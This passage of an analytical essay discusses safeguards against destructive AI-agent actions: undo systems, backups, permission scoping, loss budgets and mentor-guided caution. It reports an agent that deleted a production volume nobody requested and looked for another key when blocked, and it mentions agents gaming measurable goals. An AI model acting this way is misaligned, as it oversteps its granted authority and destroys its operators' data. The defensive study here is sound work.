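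A delay works better for deletions than for messages. A soft delete makes the data disappear immediately, so users are likely to complain while the company can still restore it. If the mail service holds 2,000 messages containing the wrong price list for ten minutes, no customer can report the mistake in that time because none has received it, so someone inside the company has to check the messages before they go out.

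Delaying deletion can also cause problems. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reports trying five times to remove a volume that Railway had already queued for deletion. The API had reported success, but the volume was still on the list, and the message didn't mention the 48-hour wait. An agent could make the same mistake and look for a more forceful way to delete the volume. In another thread, *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer couldn't restart a service because a deleted volume still counted towards the account's storage limit.

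Clearer responses would solve the first problem. *NaSh* (2025), a proposal for a safer command line run by a language model, suggests that every service return the conditions for undoing an action, including any deadline. The agent would then learn that the deletion had worked and that somebody could reverse it until a stated time.

### Undoing an agent's work

An undo button doesn't guarantee full recovery. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes by what recovery would take and suggests a rule for each.

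| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No effect | Nothing | Act |
| Restorable | Writing back a saved state, if no outsider saw the change | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A further step with a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
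| Irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Never act alone |

Even with a log of old values, an agent can undo an action only if its own account has permission to write the saved state back.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools and labelled 115 irreversible, more than half of the 203 that change anything. The labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI, only 75 of his ratings matched the draft. Most of the others were more severe. The classification also didn't reduce the number of approval requests. In a replay of 1,209 ordinary test runs, the system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether a tool reads or writes.

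Their experiments also showed that undo can destroy other people's work. When an agent edited a file and somebody later changed a different paragraph, restoring the version saved before the agent's edit erased the later change every time. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit. If both changes affected the same line, it left the file alone for a person to sort out. The same problem occurred in databases, where removing a table the agent had created also removed a row somebody had since added.

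*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents YoloFS, one of the most thoroughly tested undo systems for agents. The system sits between the agent and the computer's files. When the agent edits, deletes or renames something, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original untouched. After each command, it saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot, but only the user can make the changes permanent.

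Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the job. For example, one script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took for normal deployment. The user could still reject the changes in those three tasks. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in one.

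YoloFS didn't hinder ordinary work. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with it and 98% without it, and needed the user 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. However, the projects in the damage test had at most 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. Both the agent and the user could easily overlook a missing file in a list of 3,000 changed files. YoloFS also covers only files on the machine, so it couldn't have reversed the request that deleted PocketOS's volume.

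Many developers rely on Git to undo changes, but it misses some. Chen and colleagues compared it with Cordon in 15 trials based on five scripted agent failures. Cordon restored the files well enough for work to resume in all 15, and the undo step typically took about four milliseconds. Git's restore and reset commands didn't let work resume in any trial, because they left behind files that Git wasn't tracking. Adding Git's cleanup command let work resume in 12 trials, but it still missed changes to file permissions. The researchers chose the failures, so these results don't show how often Git would fail in practice.

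An agent's built-in undo may have similar gaps. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, whose undo log keeps only the last 50 changes made with the agent's own file tools. OpenDev therefore also takes separate snapshots.

### Errors during recovery

An agent can also make things worse while recovering from a fault. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an action succeeds but the confirmation gets lost. Agents that simply tried again duplicated the action in 53% of 960 trials, for instance by charging for a subscription twice. In the mailing example, if the connection fails after 700 messages and the agent restarts from the beginning, 700 people get two copies.

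The usual way to prevent duplicates is an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the server recognize a repeated request and ignore it. Keys prevented every duplicate in the three tasks whose servers supported them, but many of the other servers didn't, so the overall duplicate rate fell only to 45%. The main experiment used two small models, but even a better model needs a way to check whether the first request went through, because it can't tell from a lost confirmation alone.

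For actions on outside services, some systems plan a second action that makes up for the first. *POLAR* (2026) describes two such systems. SagaLLM prepares these compensating actions in advance, and STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions for a separate agent to reverse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and the ability to undo outside effects was even rarer.

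### Backups that the agent can't delete

When undo fails, the company needs a backup that the agent's credential can't delete along with the original. Jarmak recommends keeping the means of recovery out of reach of any single failure, and warns that a recovery procedure can pass its test while depending on a credential that could destroy it.

Railway's delay has reduced this problem but not removed it. Railway's *Backups* still includes the warning about wiped volumes that Crane cited, and customers can restore a backup only to the project and environment it came from. A company that wants an independent copy has to keep one elsewhere. A developer who treats Git's history as a backup also needs a separate copy, because Git stores that history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete, as Zhong and colleagues point out.

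One solution is to use separate accounts. A backup program runs under its own account, reads the live data and writes copies to storage that the agent's account can't change. A third account, which only a few people can use, restores the copies. The separation fails if the agent can read the backup account's key.

Write-once storage is stronger because nobody can change or delete a copy once it is saved. Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026) describes backups of this kind that even the account's administrator can't remove. Snowflake sells the feature, but its reasoning is sound. An agent needs broad access to do useful work, so a mistake that damages the original data can also damage copies under the same account and roles. The drawback is that a company using these backups can't delete a copy early either, even if it contains a password or customer data that the company should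 erase.

A company also needs copies of its data from before the mistake. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days and weekly ones for 27. If an agent starts entering wrong prices and nobody notices for ten days, every daily backup contains the errors, and only a weekly one can predate them. Restoring it would also discard any correct changes made since. If a volume disappears just before the next daily backup, the company loses almost a day's work. A company can confirm that its backups are usable only by practicing a restore, as GitLab learned when it found that its daily backups had been failing.

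### What nobody can undo

Restoring saved data can't undo some effects. Deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. If an agent publishes a secret key, the company can cancel the key, but it can't take back customer records that outsiders have already used the key to read. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify disclosure as irreversible even when somebody can delete the stored message. For the same reason, YoloFS asks the user before an agent reads sensitive files.

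A settled payment may be partly recoverable, but getting the money back can depend on the recipient's cooperation, and fees may be lost. *NaSh* notes that a cloud service may be able to undo an action but not the charge for it.

Permanent loss is common among reported accidents. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved harm that nobody could fully repair, 29% took substantial effort to fix and 31% were easy to fix. People probably report permanent losses more often than easy repairs, so their true share is likely lower.

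### A budget for the loss that remains

Companies can limit the total of these losses as well as each one. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose an irreversibility budget, which deducts an amount for each action based on the loss that would remain after recovery. Parkinson and colleagues contrast this with their own budget, which deducts for each minute of access.

Software outside the agent keeps one running balance for all the company's agents. Before each action, the software adds the action's charge to the balance, and it removes the charge only if somebody cancels the action. If an action would take the balance over the budget, the software refuses it or passes it to a person.

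In the purchasing simulation, the charge is 52% of an order's value, so a $15,000 order uses $7,800 of the budget. A $250,000 budget covers 32 such orders, whereas charging the full price would allow only 16. The average loss after recovery is 25%, so if all 32 orders went wrong, the loss would be about $120,000, well within the budget.

The shared budget kept exposure within the company's limit in all 300 simulated runs with correct charges. Separate limits for each agent were safe with ten agents, but with 1,000 agents exposure reached 48 times the company's limit. The shared budget also blocked legitimate work. It allowed only 14% of purchases during a sudden burst, and once the money was committed, ordinary orders had to wait for the budget to refill.

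Setting the charges too low is much more dangerous than setting them too high. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler set them at half the correct level, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs without any warning. When they set them at four times the correct level, the agents could carry out only 5% of the work by value, which a company would notice immediately. A deletion should therefore get a low charge only after somebody has restored the data from a copy that the agent can't reach.

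## Which human limits permissions can restore

A person's routine command is usually low-risk because the person has narrow access, works slowly, knows which system is live, stops to ask when something looks wrong, and has to answer for the result. Permissions can give an agent narrow access, but they do less for the other four limits, and for some of those nothing works well yet.

### The five limits, one at a time

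If an agent's credential works only in staging, the provider refuses its requests to change production, just as it would refuse an employee's. Permissions restore narrow access well, provided the agent can't find a broader credential. They also need upkeep, because people whose jobs change usually stop using their old access, while a token keeps working. Surapani and colleagues point out that a token can outlast its task, and that a call that is valid as the first step of a long task may not be valid as the fiftieth.

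Most permissions limit what an agent may do but not how often, so a company has to imitate human pace with other controls, such as caps, slower sending and credentials that work a fixed number of times. In the invented loss example, the agent with narrow access still caused 100 times the daily loss of the person with narrow access, because it made 100 times as many changes. Caps restore only part of the benefit of human slowness, because a capped agent works slowly whether or not anybody is checking the results.

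Permissions can keep an agent from damaging the live system even if it doesn't know which system is live. Abdelwahab writes that people can tell production from staging even if the API makes no distinction. An administrator who issues a staging-only credential builds that knowledge into the service's checks. The administrator has to set the boundary correctly, because the service will enforce a mistaken one just as strictly. If a job involves both systems, the company needs another safeguard, such as the version marker that keeps Prisma 8 from running a migration on a database at the wrong version.

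Denying permission stops one action, but it doesn't make the agent ask for help. The PocketOS agent responded to a credential problem by looking for another key. Approval prompts come closer to the human habit of stopping to ask, but somebody has to decide in advance which actions need one. People also stop for reasons nobody listed, such as finding that a "spare" disk is nearly full. Some newer models do stop and report, though how often depends on the model and the prompt. No control yet reliably makes an agent pause in situations the control's designers didn't foresee.

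Nothing yet gives an agent a personal reason to fear the consequences of a mistake, so companies can imitate only the accountability that follows one. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge later. They find that few documented systems reliably achieve all three. Good records help people repair the damage and may make those who set an agent's permissions more careful. Jarmak would assign responsibility only to those who have control, which would make whoever set the agent's permissions more responsible than an employee who approved an unreadable prompt.

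### A limit that doesn't depend on the agent's judgment

The best argument for least privilege is that it works whatever the agent believes. The PocketOS agent apparently guessed that its deletion would affect only staging. If its token hadn't allowed it to delete production disks, the guess wouldn't have mattered.

Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with training a model never to do something. Training makes the action less likely, but how much less depends on the input and the context. Older security mechanisms, such as a processor's refusal to run code from protected memory, behave the same way every time. Their example is a safeguard that correctly denies unauthorized requests 99% of the time. They worry about attackers exploiting the other 1%, but in a busy company a harmful request could also get through by chance. If an agent made 200 harmful requests a year, a service that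 correctly enforced a narrow credential would refuse them all, while the 99% safeguard would have an 87% chance of letting at least one through, assuming its failures were independent.

Surapani and colleagues add that developers train agents on measurable stand-ins for what they want, and that agents sometimes satisfy the measure while defeating its purpose. They conclude that the final decision about whether an action is authorized should be made outside the model. They still value training because it makes the model propose unauthorized actions less often.

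A correctly scoped token would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, but PocketOS may not have been able to create one, because Railway's narrower tokens don't seem to separate managing domains from deleting disks. The argument for least privilege is therefore strongest when the platform has fine-grained permissions and the agent can't reach other credentials.

### Right and wrong messages

An agent with permission to send messages can still send the wrong one. Surapani and colleagues observe that a sandbox may stop a command that would erase a whole disk, but can't determine whether the user's task authorizes a particular email. This is hard to check partly because the software with access to the task and the conversation runs close to the model, where the agent may be able to bypass it. The mail service is much harder to bypass, but it usually receives only a valid credential and a message.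 There is no widely used format for recording the purpose a person approved so that the mail service could check it.

Suppose an agent writes to one of a company's 30 suppliers about a new order. A rule that allows messages only to the supplier named in the order prevents the agent from messaging the other 29, but doesn't stop it from giving the wrong price or ordering 500 pallets instead of 50. The company could add a rule about quantities, but it would have to foresee each kind of mistake, and some messages are wrong only in their tone or timing.

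Least privilege doesn't prevent people from making mistakes within their permissions either. An airline clerk with permission to make bookings can book the wrong flight, and the airline relies on the clerk, the passenger and a cancellation procedure to correct the mistake. This is a good reason to add review and a means of recovery, but excluding the 29 wrong suppliers is still worthwhile.

### Harmless permissions that combine

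An agent can pass the permission check on every tool it uses and still cause harm by combining tools. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "permission laundering". In its example, an agent reads a confidential document, summarizes it and sends the summary outside the company. This could easily happen by accident, for instance if an agent writing to a supplier included a figure from an internal price review.

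Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) distinguishes a program's permissions from its authority. Its permissions are the actions it can perform on things it can access directly. Its authority is every effect it can cause, including through other programs. In the paper's example, Alice has permission to read a file and Bob doesn't. If Alice sends Bob copies, he has the authority to read the file without the permission. His authority depends on how Alice behaves as well as on what the system permits.

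Miller and Shapiro think it is unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle means least permission or least authority, and say the difference is enormous. A reviewer who checks only permissions could approve both Alice's and Bob's but miss what the two can do together. In *Authority Analysis for Least Privilege Environments*, Murray and Lowe similarly criticize conventional analyses for identifying the permissions a program can acquire but not the indirect effects it can cause.

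Separate agents' permissions can also combine to allow something that no single agent could do. Suppose one agent can read payroll records and write to a shared folder, while another can email anything in that folder to contractors. Together, they can send payroll records to a contractor. A company with 20 agents has 190 pairs to check, plus any longer chains. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analysing such combinations at the design stage to find those that need an approval step or narrower permissions.

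ChainCaps restricts where combined data can go while the agent is running. Each piece of data carries a list of permitted destinations, and anything made from several pieces may go only where all of them may go. Suppose the price review may go to the user and the finance folder, while the supplier's email may go to the user, the finance folder and the supplier. A summary of both may go only to the user and the finance folder, so the software refuses to send it to the supplier. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) takes a similar approach, combining the policies of every tool in a chain and rejecting any path that they don't all allow.

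Jiang and colleagues report that ChainCaps did better than two simpler protections in replay experiments. They limit their claims to data movements that the software can observe, and they assume that the tools' descriptions are accurate. The lists can only shrink, so an agent that combines many sources during a long task may end up with a harmless report it can't send to anyone. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, consider limits on combined access one of the main unsolved problems. This objection is serious for least privilege as companies usually practise it, one tool at a time, but less damaging to the principle itself, which can apply to authority as well as permissions.

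### The same permission in a more capable agent

If authority depends on behaviour, a company can change an agent's authority by changing its model, without changing any permissions. Miller and Shapiro don't discuss AI, so this is an inference from their definition. Surapani and colleagues make a related point about information. A more capable agent can derive more facts that no single source contains. For example, an older model with access to calendars and travel bookings might summarize each correctly, while a newer one might work out from them that the company is about to buy a competitor and mention it in staff meeting notes.

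How much a better model matters depends on how the owner judged the permissions to be safe. Miller and Shapiro describe a cautious estimate of authority, which considers only how permissions are arranged and so assumes that every program is hostile, and a tighter one, which also considers how particular programs behave. If an owner assumed that an agent with a shell can delete anything its account can delete, that estimate still holds when a better model arrives. An owner who thought the agent would never work out how to delete the backups was relying on the old model's limitations and needs to review the permissions again.

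The cautious estimate of blast radius works well for deletions, because an administrator can list the disks an agent could erase, but it works badly for conclusions drawn from data, because nobody can list everything a clever reader might infer. Withholding sensitive data and restricting recipients are more dependable ways to limit that risk. A more capable agent may also make fewer mistakes, as OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests, so it could have more authority and still do less damage.

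### Work that needs dangerous permissions

An owner can't always remove every dangerous permission, because some jobs require one. GitLab's engineer had to empty a database directory, and the Railway customer with two volumes in one place had to delete one of them. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a trade-off, which the owner has to settle for each task, between giving an agent more access so that it performs better and restricting it to the least it needs.

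Sometimes a job seems to need broad access only because of how the tool works. Miller and Shapiro compare two ways to copy a file on Unix. With the command "cp", the user types two file names and the program opens the files itself, so it needs access to any file the user might name. With "cat", the user can have the command line open the two files and pass them to the program, which needs access to nothing else. On ordinary systems "cat" still runs with all the user's access, but a safer system could remove the access it doesn't need without breaking the program.

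A company can redesign an agent's tools in the same way. For example, Prisma plans a migration service that would change the database on the agent's behalf. According to Madden, the service could first try the change on a copy of the production database, then back up the original and apply the change.

Redesign doesn't help when the job is to delete a production disk. Whoever grants the permission can still limit it to one named disk and withdraw it afterwards, but then they have to pick the right disk. If the agent has to choose, it is in much the same position as GitLab's engineer, and the company has to rely on confirmation, caps and backups.

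### Three explanations for the same accidents

Writers on these accidents blame too much access, poor judgment by the agent, or badly designed tools. Steve Jones blames access in Voice of the DBA, where he writes that AI agents aren't necessarily smarter or better than people, "Just faster", and need separate rights because of their speed. Abdelwahab puts more weight on the agent's judgment. Yang and colleagues' ToolPrivBench supports this view, as many of the models it tested chose needlessly powerful tools.

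Madden, who like Abdelwahab has a product to defend, argues that these accidents "aren't really agent failures. They're tool failures." In this view, database tools have for decades relied on users to avoid dangerous commands, and agents run into the same hazards faster.

The PocketOS accident fits all three explanations, and Abdelwahab's post contains parts of each. The token allowed more than its job required, the agent chose a deletion nobody had requested, and the API carried it out at once. Changing any of these might have prevented the loss or made it easy to reverse, so we can't tell from this accident which matters most. Jarmak's review found that many apparent failures of the model began elsewhere in the system. She recommends counterfactual tests, which ask whether a failure would still have happened without the suspected cause.

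Researchers could run such tests on a large scale by giving agents the same tasks, with the same confusing names and misleading errors, and changing one thing at a time.

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too much access | The credential's scope | About as many wrong attempts, but much less damage |
| Poor judgment | The model | Fewer wrong attempts with the same credential and tools |
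| Badly designed tools | Names, warnings, confirmations and undo | Fewer errors or easier recovery with the same model and credential |

Giving some of the tasks to engineers with the same broad credential and tools would also help. If the engineers did as much damage per task as the agents, poor judgment peculiar to agents would be unlikely to explain the damage.

These experiments need many runs when accidents are rare. If one run in 1,000 caused serious damage, researchers would need about 47,000 runs with a change and 47,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the change halved the rate. If they used harder tasks, where one run in 10 caused damage, about 430 runs of each kind would be enough, but the results might not apply to ordinary work.

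Railway now holds deletions made through its API for 48 hours, so it may already have some useful evidence in the number that customers cancel. If it can tell which requests came from agents, it could also compare the share cancelled for agents and for people. A much higher share for agents would suggest poor judgment by the agents, while similarly high shares for both would suggest a problem with access or the tool.

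Owners can usually replace a token without waiting for the answer, even though most of them can't retrain the model or redesign Railway's API.

### Learning caution from a human mentor

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies a theoretical version of stopping to ask, in which an agent that learns from rewards can consult a human mentor. The agent might need help when one untried action leads to high rewards forever and another to low rewards forever, because it can't tell them apart without trying one, and a wrong choice is permanent. It therefore asks the mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. Under the paper's assumptions, the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's, and it asks for help on a smaller and smaller share of steps.

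Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an idealized agent that assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world. Starting with the most probable, it collects models until their total probability passes a threshold, such as 95%, and then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result among those models. Sometimes it lets a mentor choose the action instead, for instance when it estimates that the mentor would do much better. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks the mentor to choose.

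Their safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened before, such as the deletion of a production disk. For a broad class of such events, the probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least:

1 − (1 − β)/w

Here w is the probability the agent initially gives to one particular model, which matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If w is one in a million, β has to be 99.999999% for the guarantee to reach 99%. The designers don't need to describe the event in advance, but the guarantee doesn't cover events, including disasters, that the mentor's own choices cause.

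*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a simpler agent. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes it could also suffer a large loss, −L. Once it expects good rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. The mentor takes over when the agent's expected value falls to −1. If L is 99, a 2% chance of permanent loss is enough to trigger this, because the expected value is then at most 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 99 = −1. A larger L makes the agent more cautious, but it also makes the agent avoid more harmless new actions. The agent isn't computable, and Cohen and Hutter's agent is practical only with very simple models of the world, so a company can't install either.

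None of the three papers covers an agent with broader permissions than its mentor, so this is an inference. People's habits depend on how much damage their mistakes usually do. An engineer with a staging login may delete disks without double-checking, because a mistake wastes only an hour's work. An agent that learns from those choices, or from the engineer's approvals, may learn that such deletions are safe. If the agent's credential covers the whole account, the same deletion can destroy the company's data.

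In theory, a pessimistic agent would treat the first deletion of a production disk as a new event, and would avoid it or defer to its mentor, the engineer. But the engineer might choose to delete the disk out of habit, and the guarantee doesn't cover the mentor's choices. A real agent might not ask at all. Plaut and colleagues assume that an agent can measure how similar two situations are, and that lessons from one carry over to others like it. But a staging disk and a production disk can look almost identical, even though losing the production disk would be far worse.

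Cohen and Hutter also warn that a mentor who intervenes to prevent disasters may not recognize a series of actions that leads to one, even if the mentor would never stumble into it alone. This matters for approval prompts because an approver has to judge the agent's actions, whereas their mentor chooses actions. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that a mentor inherits the results of other policies' actions, and that researchers need to study whether the mentor can stay safe in those conditions. An engineer who takes over after an agent has changed 40 databases may be in a situation that no engineer working by hand would have created.

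If this inference is right, a person's approvals are most informative when the agent's access is no broader than the access that shaped the person's judgment. A company could first give the agent the same narrow access as the engineer and collect the engineer's approvals. If it later gives the agent access to production, it should collect new approvals from someone who knows how much damage a mistake there could do.
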